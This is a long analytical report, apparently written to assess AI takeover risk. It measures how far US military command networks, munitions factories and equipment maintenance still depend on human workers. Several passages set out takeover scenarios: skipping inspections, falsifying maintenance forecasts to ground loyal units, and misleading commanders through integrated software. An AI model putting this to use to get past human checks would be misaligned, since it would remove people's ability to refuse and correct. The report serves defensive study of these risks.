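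The AI model inside a platform needs its own entry. CSIS says Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language features. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the President ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and couldn't easily switch to other models because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work.

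Dawn reports that the Pentagon has since arranged to bring seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, into its classified networks. This is an improvement only if different commands use different models.

Using more suppliers isn't always safer. If nine companies connect to one data source, an intruder can try to reach it through any of them. Separate suppliers offer the most protection when each runs on its own data and one can keep working after the others have failed. Integration programmes try to eliminate this kind of duplication.

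### Who can change the software

An intruder or AI system that could change a weapon's software might give itself access it didn't have before. For each system, an analyst should find out who can send an update, who has to approve it, and whether a unit can refuse it or go back to the old version. The first two may be in contracts and security procedures. Interviewing crews is probably the best way to learn the third.

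Lattice shows why update rights matter most for software that connects directly to weapons. The Army's counter-drone task force chose it to link sensors with "effectors", the equipment that stops a drone, such as interceptors and jammers. In DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities* (2026), an Anduril manager describes the steps Lattice will support as detection, tracking, classification and "ultimately engagement". That suggests Lattice is meant to reach the level of commanding fire, though a person may still have to approve each shot.

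The same manager says software makes rapid updates possible, and he promises to improve Lattice continuously. Rapid updates have a good military purpose because an enemy can modify its drones quickly. But neither his remarks nor the Army's announcement specifies who must approve an update before it reaches a weapon. If the company can send an update to every site overnight, the only human checks are the people who inspect the code at the company and those who accept it for the government.

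A commander can sometimes stop an update. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, recounts that a US warship captain who was unsure about using AI-based software in combat delayed installing it during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024. Steckler presents this as a case in which missing doctrine and training eroded trust. For someone studying takeover risk, it is also evidence that one person could keep a ship out of a fleet-wide change.

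A captain's right to refuse a software update may mean little in practice. If old software stops connecting to the fleet's network after 14 days, for example, the captain would have to choose between installing an update he doesn't trust and losing the operational picture that every other ship is using. An analyst should look up how long a unit can run an old version and what it loses by doing so.

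### Working without the network

A manual fallback is a way for people to keep working when the network fails or they no longer trust it, such as voice radio, paper maps or a gun that a crew can aim by eye. The direct way to test a fallback is to switch the network off for two days during an exercise.

Suppose 40 units take part in a test with the network off. Of these, 36 can still talk to headquarters by voice, 22 can confirm that the voice belongs to a real commander, and 15 can still find and hit a target. A general preparing for war would worry most about how many units can hit a target. The number that can confirm a commander's identity may matter more for resisting an AI takeover, because a unit that can identify a false order can refuse it even if it can no longer fight well.

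A drone that carries on with its mission after losing contact shouldn't count as a manual fallback, because no person gains control of it.

Successful integration tends to weaken fallbacks. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), Stanley says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. The Army also plans to retire some of its older communications and computing equipment as NGC2 arrives. Analysts need to know whether any of these older systems still work and whether anyone remembers how to use them, even though many were probably worse than their replacements.

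People may also be unwilling to use a fallback that works. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, who said the number of targets the military could process in a day reportedly rose from fewer than 100 to 1,000 with image recognition, and to 5,000 after Claude was added to Maven. If those figures are right, going back to manual work would cut that capacity by at least 98 percent. A commander with a vague suspicion about the software would find it very hard to switch it off during a war.

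### Nuclear forces

By March 2026 the US military was using Maven in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). These include Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. A Palantir executive had told Breaking Defense (2024) that Strategic Command would be a logical customer.

This doesn't mean that Maven can send a launch order. Strategic Command has other work, and its staff could use Maven for planning without connecting it to nuclear weapons. An analyst should rate nuclear command separately from the rest of the force and give the first two levels as much attention as the last. Software that only supplied warnings and advice could still do enormous harm if it wrongly convinced a president that missiles were on the way.

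### Whether the systems really connect

Since 2019, the Pentagon has been trying to connect its forces under a concept it calls Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Sensors and commanders on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, including those of allies, would share data. Official accounts of the effort are optimistic, and The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) is a typical example.

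GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that after six years the armed services were still pursuing their projects largely in isolation. The Defense Department had no framework to guide its investments or measure progress toward its goals. Overly strict classification kept commanders from sharing data, and the officials GAO interviewed didn't know of anyone working to fix the problem. GAO still listed all three of its recommendations as open in July 2026. Without a way to measure its progress, the department may also not know what share of its weapons accept digital orders.

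The Army's network has better test results. Military Times reports that in May 2026 Anduril ran it at two sites in Colorado with more than 160 field computers, 2,500 devices and 40 applications, under simulated cyber and electronic attack. After a larger exercise in July, the Army declared it ready to expand. But I Corps units may be thousands of miles apart, with connections that keep dropping out, so the Colorado test is only modest evidence that the network will work for them.

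GAO also found that the Army had no detailed schedule showing which units would get the network in which year, and no estimate of its lifetime cost. It reported that Army evaluators concluded the communications links were resilient in a test in early 2026, but added that the test hadn't pushed them to full capacity.

Steckler describes how two machines built to connect can still work badly together. From 2014 the Army paired Apache attack helicopters with Shadow surveillance drones, which the manufacturer had designed so that an Apache pilot could take control of them. The drones took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather the helicopters could handle. The pilots were already busy, and the drone controls weren't well integrated into the cockpit. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed.

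Anyone relying on the Shadow's manual would have wrongly recorded that an Apache pilot could task it. Official reports would have supported the mistake, because the Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing the end of the programme. Steckler's own squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the idea.

Newer drones have similar problems. Steckler writes that in Ukraine, getting AI software to work with the many kinds of drone takes hours of engineering. He warns that even mature autonomous systems will remain isolated tools without shared infrastructure for managing them.

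Steckler's evidence is compatible with Maven's rapid growth, since he writes mainly about drones in ordinary units and accepts that Maven has sped up targeting at higher commands. The sources suggest that the American military has integrated its data and advice much further than its weapons, except perhaps in counter-drone defences, which have to react very fast. If so, software could mislead a large part of the force well before it could direct many weapons.

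The barriers to connecting weapons might not last through a major war. Steckler expects that in a war with a country like China, political resistance would fade quickly and bureaucratic delays would shorten, although connecting so many systems would still be difficult. The number of Maven users doubled within eight months of January 2026, a period that included the much smaller war with Iran. An annual count of users and connected weapons may be enough in peacetime, but analysts should update it every month or two during a war.

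## Measuring automation in munitions and weapons factories

An AI system that took control of a military's network would get only the weapons that already existed. In a long war it would soon run short of shells and drones, and for now it would need people to make more. An analyst can measure how much production depends on people in four ways, listed from best to worst:

- labor hours per weapon across the whole supply chain
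- labor hours per weapon in final assembly
- output per worker
- robots per 10,000 workers

### From labor hours to robot counts

To count labor across the supply chain, an analyst lists everything that goes into one weapon and adds up the hours people spent on each item. Suppliers rarely publish their hours, but the analyst can estimate missing figures by multiplying an item's price by its industry's average hours of labor per dollar of sales. If a casing costs $200 and its industry uses 5 hours per $1,000 of sales, the casing took about one hour. That hour doesn't include making the steel, which needs a separate entry. The total should also include labor spent on rejected parts. If a factory scraps one casing in five, each good casing takes the labor of 1.25 casings.

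The analyst also has to decide how far back in the supply chain to count human labor. The people who built a forging press hardly matter over one year, but they would matter to a force that had to sustain itself for decades.

The total doesn't show whose refusal would stop production. Fuze makers might contribute a tenth of the hours in a shell, but no shell gets a fuze without them. ProPublica's investigation *Fiasco in the Factory* notes that in 2022 General Dynamics made all the metal bodies for 155 mm artillery shells in the United States, mainly at a century-old plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania. Analysts should list such bottlenecks next to the total.

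Final assembly hours are easier to find because manufacturers advertise them. In a company statement carried by ASDNews (2026), Anduril claims that workers can assemble a version of its Barracuda-500M missile in 30 hours with ten common hand tools. It isn't clear whether this means 30 hours of labor or 30 hours of elapsed time, which would be 90 hours of labor for a team of three. The figure also excludes the labor of making the parts, 70 percent of which are commodity components. A manufacturer that buys finished wings instead of building them can cut its assembly hours without automating anything.

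Output per worker can be calculated from only two numbers. Military Times' *Lockheed invests $300M in Texas plant to feed missile surge* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin's plant in Grand Prairie, Texas, made 250,000 missile parts in 2025 with nearly 800 production employees, or about 310 parts per employee. The ratio would rise without any new automation if the plant made more brackets and fewer nose cones, or if everyone worked overtime.

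Robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 workers, is the weakest measure because it counts robots whether or not they replace anyone. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, publishes it for countries and for industries such as cars and electronics. The federation has no category for weapons, and its definition of a robot excludes ordinary computer-controlled machine tools. Lockheed expects to install nearly 100 more high-precision machines at Grand Prairie by the end of 2026, and most of them probably wouldn't count as robots.

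National figures also depend heavily on who counts as a worker. The federation counted about two million robots in Chinese factories in 2024. With 40 million factory workers, that is 500 robots per 10,000 workers, but broader counts of Chinese factory employment exceed 100 million, which would put the density below 200.

### A shell from the steel mill to the gun

The standard American 155 mm shell, the M795, is made in several workplaces. Steelworkers first make a steel alloy that breaks into many fragments. At a metal parts factory, machines heat blocks of this steel, press and stretch them into hollow bodies, and cut them to size. The finished body weighs about 75 pounds, according to an Army notice on the contracting site SamSearch. The factory welds a band around it near the base to make the shell spin as it leaves the gun. It then coats and paints the body and screws a lifting plug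 into the nose.

Workers send the shell bodies on pallets to a loading plant, which fills them with TNT. The government may supply the bodies, but the loading contractor has to buy the TNT, according to another notice on G2Xchange. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s and has relied on imports, so some of the labor that goes into an American shell is foreign.

A different factory makes the fuze, which sets off the explosive, and soldiers often fit it at the gun. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) includes a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier installing fuzes during a combat mission. The propellant charge that fires the shell comes from yet another plant.

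The hours in this table are invented. They illustrate what would happen if robots took over 80 percent of the labor in final assembly, which here means the work done at the loading plant.

| Step | Work that people still do | Hours before robots | Hours after robots |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Steel | Mine ore, run furnaces | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shell body | Set up presses, change tools, check dimensions | 2.5 | 2.5 |
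| Explosives | Run and inspect the chemical plant | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fuze | Assemble and test small parts | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Final assembly | Fill, inspect and pack shells | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Transport | Load and drive trucks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **10.0** | **7.6** |

Final assembly accounts for 30 percent of the labor, so the total falls by much less than 80 percent:

0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, or 24 percent

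The loading plant's operator could accurately report that 80 percent of the plant's work was automated, even though each shell still took a total of 7.6 hours of human labor. Even if robots did all the final assembly, total human labor per shell would fall by only 30 percent. It is even easier to overlook suppliers' labor with small drones, because the company that assembles them often buys the motors, batteries and circuit boards.

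### What official statistics leave out

The Army classifies the loading of 155 mm shells under industry code 332993, which covers ammunition other than small arms. The US Census Bureau publishes employment and sales at this level of detail. Missiles, steel and explosives have separate codes, but this one also includes bombs, mines and grenades, so a shift from shells to bombs could look like a change in productivity. Price changes can also look like productivity changes. If the price of a shell doubles during a war and the factory changes nothing, its sales per worker double.

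The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes more frequent figures on jobs. It also estimates how many jobs in each industry are supported by a given amount of spending on another industry's products, which gives a quick first estimate of supply-chain labor. The estimate uses averages for broad industries, so it treats the steel in a shell like the steel in a filing cabinet, and a table of domestic jobs leaves out workers who make TNT abroad. The bureau withholds figures that could reveal one employer's data, a common problem in an industry with few plants. It counts temporary workers under the agencies that employ them, so a factory that switches to agency staff could seem to have automated.

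GAO and the inspectors general can demand records that outsiders never see, but they mostly compare output, cost and schedule with a program's targets and seldom report labor hours.

### The US Army's new shell lines

The most reliable public figures on American shell production come from the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). The Army set out to raise production from about 14,000 shells a month to 100,000 by October 2025. By March 2026 it had reached 36,000, as Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) reports. Inspectors called shell bodies "the limiting factor", in a passage that Army Times (2026) quotes. Four factories were supposed to supply them:

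| Factory | Planned bodies a month | Bodies a month in March 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| **Total** | **101,000** | **about 46,000** |

Together, the factories made about 10,000 more shell bodies a month than the number of finished shells. The extra bodies may have been waiting to be filled with explosives, and Altman reports that the Army had also missed its goal for loading capacity. An analyst who counted shell bodies would have overestimated the production of finished shells by more than a quarter.

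The Mesquite plant had not produced a usable shell body by March 2026, although the Army had praised its "high levels of automation" when it opened in May 2024. General Dynamics had chosen machines for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt them to the longer and heavier M795. The Army accepted the risk because the machines were available and adapting them seemed faster than ordering new ones.

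ProPublica interviewed 36 people who work or used to work for General Dynamics, the Army, the Pentagon or the White House. Former workers described robot arms that became soaked in oil and caught fire while moving hot steel. Other robots swung out of control or dropped the steel on the floor. Workers had to take turns regularly pounding the presses with a sledgehammer. After General Dynamics missed eight deadlines, the Army halted two of the three production lines in August 2025. A company spokesman said ProPublica's reporting mischaracterised what happened but didn't specify any errors.

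CBS News' *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts* (2026) reports that the Army spent $469 million on the plant, while the Army told ProPublica it was $533 million. General Dynamics will now put in its own money. Altman cites a Bloomberg report that the company plans to spend $200 million and replace the Turkish equipment. The Army now plans to have two lines making 20,000 shell bodies a month, but inspectors noted that the plan doesn't explain how the plant will reach that output.

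An analyst who measured robot density would probably have ranked Mesquite among the most automated shell plants in the country. Measuring labor hours per usable shell body would have revealed the failure immediately, because the plant used a lot of labor without producing any usable ones.

The Army is also building new loading plants. One in Parsons, Kansas, should finish 12,000 shells a month at full capacity (Chambers, 2026, *The U.S. Army and Day & Zimmermann inaugurate new artillery load, assemble*). The Army credits "enhanced automation" but doesn't report the number of workers or hours, so outsiders can't check how much labor the automation saves. In August 2025, the Army awarded a $635 million contract for a new artillery complex in Iowa (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). It broke ground 11 months later on the complex, which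 will replace a production line from the Second World War (Chambers, 2026, *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa*).

### Company claims about automated factories

Anduril's Arsenal-1 factory in Ohio builds the Fury, a semi-autonomous combat drone that flies alongside crewed fighter jets. Workers assemble it by hand at 22 workstations. "We are definitely automation-free to start here," production head John Malone says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026).

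Malone used to work at Tesla, where he saw an attempt to automate everything threaten production of the Model 3 car. In Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026), he says early production will show which tasks to automate, perhaps painting and moving the aircraft between stations. His account and the failure at Mesquite suggest that robots are a poor way to expand a new production line quickly. If so, a government that wants weapons quickly may automate its factories later than it hopes to.

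Most of the labor that goes into a Fury may take place outside Arsenal-1. Anduril says 94 percent of the aircraft's components are commercially available, and its engine is a type used in business jets. Counting only the workers at Arsenal-1 would leave out the people who make these parts.

About 30 people started production in March 2026. By late July, when the factory finished its first aircraft, it had about 140 workers, according to WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026). In October, the company announced that the factory had passed 300 employees, according to J News Network's *Anduril's Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026). In March, it had expected 250 by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* (2026). Some of these workers may be preparing to build other weapons,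 so dividing the number of Furies by the number of employees could understate productivity. Ohio also gives Anduril a tax credit for creating jobs, so the company has a reason to hire people even for work a robot might be able to do.

Anduril says the line could make 150 aircraft a year. It hasn't said how many it will make, according to Military Times' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026). Reporters have seen the workstations and a finished aircraft, but the figure of 150 is still a company estimate.

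Chris Power, chief executive of the California start-up Hadrian, wants the company's new submarine parts factory in Alabama to be "about 80 percent automated", according to Breaking Defense (2026). Defense One (2026) lists welding, machining, fabrication, assembly, inspection and testing among the tasks for robots and other automation. The 80 percent target could refer to the share of tasks, hours or machines.

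The factory opened in March 2026, but Hadrian began its first round of hiring there only in September. *Hadrian starts hiring at the Shoals submarine plant* (Everett, 2026) reports that the company aims to employ more than 100 people by the end of 2026 and 900 by the end of 2029. If those 900 did 20 percent of the labor, the same output without automation would take 4,500 people. Nobody runs a manual version of the factory, so this estimate would be hard to test even at full production.

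Hadrian's factory in Mesa, Arizona, would be a better test because it makes parts for missiles and other munitions, and production has begun. ABC15's *Hadrian opens huge automated military, aerospace products factory in East Valley* reports that the factory cost $200 million and is expected to employ 350 people. An analyst would still need to know the factory's output and the hours worked to produce it.

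Training time may matter as much as the number of workers in determining whether a strike could stop production. Hadrian (2026) says it designed its software so that technicians with little manufacturing experience can become fully productive within 30 days. If that works, the company could replace strikers in about a month, so 900 of these technicians might have less power to stop production than 100 welders with years of training.

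The German arms company Rheinmetall opened a shell plant at Unterlüß in August 2025. It plans to make 350,000 artillery shells a year there from 2027 with about 500 workers, or about 700 shells per worker. Those are company targets, and the ratio is comparable with one for Scranton only if both plants do the same steps, because a plant that fills its shells with explosive needs more people than one that only makes the bodies.

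### When output grows because of hiring

A factory can double its output by doubling its staff, so a rise in production doesn't show that it has automated anything. An analyst can separate the two causes:

growth in output = growth in labor × growth in output per unit of labor

Anduril's plan for Arsenal-1 is a clear example of growth through hiring. The company first aims to make about 50 aircraft a year, and would reach 150 by hiring more people and running three shifts a day. If each shift has the same number of workers, labor and output both triple, so output per worker stays the same.

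Lockheed's plans for the PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor missile for the Patriot system, look different. The company wants to triple its capacity by the end of 2030 while adding about 650 jobs at its plant in Camden, Arkansas, a 50 percent increase, according to Primary Ignition's *Lockheed Martin Missile Production Gets $300M Texas Plant Expansion* (2026). If the whole workforce made these missiles and output tripled:

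3 = 1.5 × 2

Output per worker would double. Robots could explain that, but so could overtime, fewer interruptions or more work by suppliers. Boeing plans to triple its output of seekers, the missile's guidance component, and expects hundreds of direct and indirect jobs around Huntsville, Alabama. Labor hours per missile across the whole supply chain could therefore fall much less than the figures for Camden suggest. Lockheed plans to create 6,000 jobs across the country as it expands munitions production, so it doesn't expect machines to do all the extra work.

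A drop in employment can also be mistaken for automation. A factory that loses half its workers may have bought robots, or it may have lost half its orders. To tell which, the analyst needs figures for output, hours worked and the share of parts bought from suppliers, all for the same year. A change in any one of them is a reason to check the other two.

Volume still matters for takeover risk because stockpiles delay the effect of a strike. An army that has a million shells and fires 5,000 a day could keep firing for 200 days after workers at every shell factory went on strike, whether people or robots had made the shells.

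## Measuring the human labor that keeps equipment working

An army with a 200-day supply of shells can use them only while its guns work, and guns, trucks and aircraft all break down. Sustainment is the military term for keeping this equipment running, and it covers maintenance, spare parts, fuel, transport and supply.

### From maintenance hours to people

The standard measure for aircraft is maintenance man-hours per flight hour, the number of hours mechanics work for each hour an aircraft flies. For a ship, an analyst can divide maintenance hours by days at sea, and for a vehicle by kilometres driven. These ratios can mislead when equipment sits idle. A parked tank's seals and batteries still deteriorate, so an army that drives its tanks less will record more maintenance hours per kilometre even if its mechanics work no more hours in total.

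Suppose an air force has 100 aircraft, each flies 250 hours a year, and each flight hour takes 20 hours of maintenance:

100 × 250 × 20 = 500,000 hours a year

500,000 ÷ 1,600 ≈ 313 people

The 1,600 is the assumed number of hours a mechanic spends working on aircraft each year. A 40-hour week gives 2,080 paid hours, and leave, training and other duties take up the rest. In a war, each mechanic might work 2,400 hours on aircraft, so 208 of them could do the same work. An analyst who saw only the staff numbers might conclude that the air force had automated a third of its maintenance.

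For the F-35, a crewed fighter, Defense Daily reports 4.79 hours for the Air Force's version, 7.48 for the Marine Corps' and 7.55 for the Navy's, all below the required maximum of nine. The figures are from January 2022 (Aviation Today, 2022). At 4.79 hours, the imaginary fleet would need only 75 mechanics.

The F-35's reported ratio of maintenance hours to flight hours seems implausibly low. Defense Daily asked the programme office how the aircraft had met its requirement when only 59 percent of the Air Force's version were fit to fly a mission, but the office didn't answer. The article suggests that the office may have counted only the maintenance done in the field. An aircraft that sits in a hangar for months without parts also barely affects the ratio, because it adds no flight hours and probably few maintenance hours. Mechanics take parts from such aircraft to repair others.

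### What a squadron's hours leave out

Squadron mechanics inspect aircraft and make everyday repairs, while depots overhaul and rebuild them. The US Air Force has three depots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unplanned Depot Repairs on the Rise, but USAF Metric Undercounts Delays*. Aircraft go there at set points, such as after a certain number of flight hours, so a strike at a depot might take months to ground much of a fleet. GAO found that officials often moved their target dates after unplanned work came up, so depot data left out some of the delays.

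Aircraft also depend on people who make and deliver spare parts. GAO's *Air Force and Navy Aviation* (2022) describes two rates that separate this dependence from the need for mechanics: the share of time an aircraft can't fly any mission because it needs maintenance, and the share of time it can't fly because a part is missing. Defense Daily put the F-35's rate for missing parts at 17 to 18 percent, against a permitted maximum of 10 percent, and robot mechanics couldn't have fixed those aircraft without the parts.

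The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses costs for Congress, counts more of the people who support a unit. CBO's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2016) counts 340 military personnel in a destroyer's own unit and 720 after adding support units and a share of administration. For an armored brigade, the count rises from 4,200 to 17,450. These totals include everyone from cooks to personnel clerks, so they overstate how many people could stop the unit by refusing to work. They also leave out contractors.

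Contractors can be hard to find in official staff numbers, even when they work on the flight line. Amentum says in *RPA O&M* that it maintains Reaper and Global Hawk drones for the Air Force and provides pilots and sensor operators for Reaper takeoffs and landings. The Department of Defense's *MQ-9 Reaper December 2017 SAR* (2017), a report to Congress on the programme, lists General Atomics and Raytheon as suppliers of depot repair, spare parts management, software maintenance and field technicians. The same contracts cover collecting and entering maintenance data, so an analyst measuring the Air Force's reliance on contractors may have to use data that the contractors recorded.

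### Support staff for one drone patrol

The Reaper has no widely published figure for maintenance man-hours per flight hour, but an analyst can estimate one from staffing. Adding up the roles that The Guardian listed in 2015 for a 24-hour patrol of one area gives:

| Role | People |
|---|---:|
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Video analysis | 30 |
| Pilots and sensor operators | 28 |
| Weapons tactics | 16 |
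| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Mission coordination | 10 |
| **Total** | **212** |

Pilots and sensor operators make up only 13 percent of the staff, so software that flew the drone by itself would leave most staff jobs in place.

The 55 maintainers at the launch airfield look after four aircraft, which together keep one in the air all year:

55 × 1,600 ÷ (24 × 365) ≈ 10 hours of labor per hour of patrol

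Including all 77 maintainers raises the estimate to 14. The other 22 work at the control and analysis centers, presumably on ground stations, computers and communications links. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI21-101_ACCSUP_ADD_C* (2023), a set of maintenance rules, tracks the aircraft, its ground control system and its communications equipment separately. A figure for the aircraft alone could therefore omit labor the aircraft needs to fly.

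The 10-hour estimate for a large drone counts all the working time of everyone on the roster, including time spent waiting for the next landing, whereas the F-35 figure should count only recorded maintenance hours. The drone estimate also leaves out flights to and from the patrol area, and including them would lower the ratio. A large drone therefore doesn't necessarily need twice as much maintenance as an F-35.

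Mechanics per aircraft is a worse basis for comparison because it ignores how much each aircraft flies. The Guardian's patrol has about 14 launch-site maintainers per aircraft, and the hypothetical fighter fleet has three. But the Department of Defense's cost estimates imply that a Reaper flies about 1,800 hours a year, seven times as many as each of those fighters.

CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* finds that remotely piloted surveillance aircraft have needed fewer people per flying hour than crewed ones, but commanders wanted so many more flights that the military didn't reduce its personnel overall. Total staffing alone would not have shown this gain in efficiency. The number of people needed for each patrol matters more than total staffing for assessing takeover risk, because an AI system might need to keep only a few patrols going.

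### Estimating unattended endurance

Unattended endurance is how long a force or function keeps working after people stop contributing labor. To estimate it, an analyst first chooses the level of output that counts as working, such as half the usual number of missions. The analyst then lists everything the equipment uses up or wears out, and divides each stock by its daily use. The shortest result is the unattended endurance. An estimate of takeover risk combines different functions in the same way, by using the shortest endurance among them.

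For a ship without a crew, breakdowns may matter more than fuel. If stopping failures occur at a constant average rate, the probability that a ship is still working after *t* days is:

P = e^(−t/m)

Here *m* is the average number of days before a failure that stops the ship. With an average of 60 days, the chance of reaching day 90 is e^(−1.5), or 22 percent. A navy that sent out ten such ships could expect about two to be still working on day 90. For each ship to have a 90 percent chance, the average would have to be about 850 days. A crewed destroyer has an unattended endurance close to zero, since its crew steers it and runs its engines.

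An air base needs a longer list. A hypothetical base has 20 large drones that fly a total of 100 hours a day. Robots can refuel and arm them, but only people can do the inspection due after every 50 flight hours. The average drone is halfway to its next inspection, so the fleet has 20 × 25 = 500 flight hours left before its inspections are due.

| What runs out | Stock | Daily use | Days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
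| Fuel (tonnes) | 600 | 20 | 30 |
| Missiles | 120 | 10 | 12 |
| Flight hours before inspection | 500 | 100 | 5 |

The base's endurance is five days if it follows the rules. But an AI system could skip inspections and accept more crashes, in which case the missiles might run out first, after 12 days. An analyst should report both numbers.

Current bases would do far worse. In AVweb's *Unmanned Aircraft Need Too Many People Says Air Force Commander*, Lieutenant General James Slife, then head of Air Force Special Operations Command, says the Reaper can fly for 32 hours but needs a local ground crew for takeoffs and landings. If everyone at the airfield stopped work, the drones already in the air could fly for at most 32 hours. Automatic landing would save the aircraft, but people would still have to refuel them before they could fly again.

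A unit with 2,000 small attack drones that launches 100 a day has enough stock for 20 days. But if only 200 of the drones are in automatic launchers and soldiers have to load the rest, the unit can keep launching for only two days without people. If a soldier has to arm each drone just before launch, it can't launch any without people. Analysts who count only the total stock will overestimate how long such a unit can fight on its own.

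### Uncrewed ships, resupply and repair

Ships provide the best public evidence of how long equipment can run unattended because they can stay out for days without refuelling. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, commissioned the *Defiant*, a 180-foot ship with no space for a crew. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* says the design should let the ship operate for up to a year without human intervention. The longest voyage for which DARPA gives a duration lasted five days, from Washington state to California in September 2025. Engineers then spent the winter making the ship more reliable.

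Three smaller vessels have made runs of similar length:

| Vessel | Longest run reported | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| *Defiant* | 5 days | Nobody on board |
| T38 Devil Ray | 8 days | Nobody on board and no escort |
| Corsair | 5 days | Operators worked on shore and in support craft |
| *Pioneer* | Just over 4 days | Staff on shore controlled it |

In 2026 the T38 ran for 192 hours up to 400 nautical miles off California, according to Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026). MarineLink's *MARTAC T38 USV Completes 8-Day Autonomous Mission Offshore* adds that the boat averaged just over four knots and deliberately ran on one engine at a time for two days. The result is good but is weak evidence that the boat could last for months. By the formula above, a boat that broke down every ten days on average would still have a 45 percent chance of running for eight days without a breakdown.

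In MarineLink's *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026), Saronic claims that its Corsair boat can loiter for more than 50 days. Its January test lasted a week, so the company probably extrapolated from fuel and power consumption. Such an estimate doesn't account for breakdowns, which could end a deployment well before the fuel runs out.

For each vessel, an analyst should record how long it has been since a person last touched it and since a person last sent it a command. The British *Pioneer* spent more than 100 hours at sea without physical intervention in June 2026, but MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* (2026) reports that a centre in Plymouth monitored and controlled it throughout. The controllers could probably have stopped that voyage by refusing to work, although mechanics couldn't have.

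Long deployments don't necessarily mean long periods without human help, either. Defense Daily's *Leidos MUSVs Successfully Operated With Navy At RIMPAC, Carrier Strike Group* (2026) reports that a medium uncrewed ship deployed with an aircraft carrier's group for the first time. Thousands of sailors travelled with it, and some may have been able to repair it.

Resupply without people is less advanced. In September 2025, with nobody aboard, the *Defiant* took on water from another vessel as a stand-in for fuel. DARPA's method still relies on people on the supplying ship, so if they refused, the voyage would end when the fuel ran out. National Law Review reports that a US Army memorandum of 1 October 2026 calls for autonomous sustainment units and for faster fielding of watercraft resupply systems by fiscal 2028. The memorandum is a reason to watch for trials, which would be much better evidence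 than an order.

Public accounts of robots repairing military equipment in the field are much harder to find. The nearest thing on the *Defiant* is a new electrical system from the boat company Arc. According to Seapower's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), which carries Arc's announcement, the system should recover from faults by itself and let people start high-voltage equipment remotely, a job that used to need an on-site technician. Arc says the ship can stay at sea for up to 90 days, a quarter of DARPA's design figure.

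Replacing a cracked pipe is much harder to automate than recovering from an electrical fault. Designers of uncrewed ships mostly avoid repairs at sea by installing backup equipment and leaving the work until the ship is in port. DARPA says the *Defiant*'s hull is simple enough for yards that service yachts and tugs to maintain. People would still do the repairs, but workers at any one naval shipyard would have less bargaining power.

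### Software that predicts breakdowns

Predictive maintenance uses data from sensors and past repairs to estimate when a part will fail. If the software predicts that a pump has about 30 flight hours left, a squadron can order a replacement and install it before a mission. A mechanic still has to remove the old pump, fit the new one and test it.

The software can save some labor by reducing unnecessary inspections and the time mechanics spend looking for faults. If these tasks take 6 of the 20 maintenance hours per flight hour, halving them would bring the total down to 17. That 15 percent saving would be useful, but the air force would still depend on its mechanics almost as much as before.

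Predictive maintenance also saves no labor if squadrons ignore it. Defense News (2022) reported GAO's finding that the American services didn't regularly replace parts on the basis of predictions, two decades after the Pentagon's first memo on the subject. GAO partly blamed a lack of support among ordinary maintainers. An audit by the Defense Department's inspector general found that the department hadn't fully implemented predictive maintenance on any of its weapon systems. Use may have grown since those reviews, but an analyst would need records of parts replaced because of a forecast to confirm it, since licences and pilot projects don't show whether maintainers act on the predictions.

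Greater reliance on the forecasts would give the software influence over which aircraft fly. An AI system that could alter the forecasts might ground a loyal squadron by falsely predicting imminent engine failures, and mechanics might take healthy engines apart. The inventory of functions should include this influence over planning even if the number of mechanics never changes.

### Drones that nobody repairs

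Small attack drones have very low maintenance hours because most of them fly once. The labor of replacing them falls on factories.

An analyst can put reusable and expendable aircraft on the same scale by adding the labor of building them to the labor of maintaining them:

labor per flight hour = maintenance hours per flight hour + hours to build ÷ flight hours before loss

With invented figures:

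| Aircraft | Maintenance hours per flight hour | Hours to build | Flight hours before loss | Total labor per flight hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crewed fighter | 20 | 80,000 | 8,000 | 30 |
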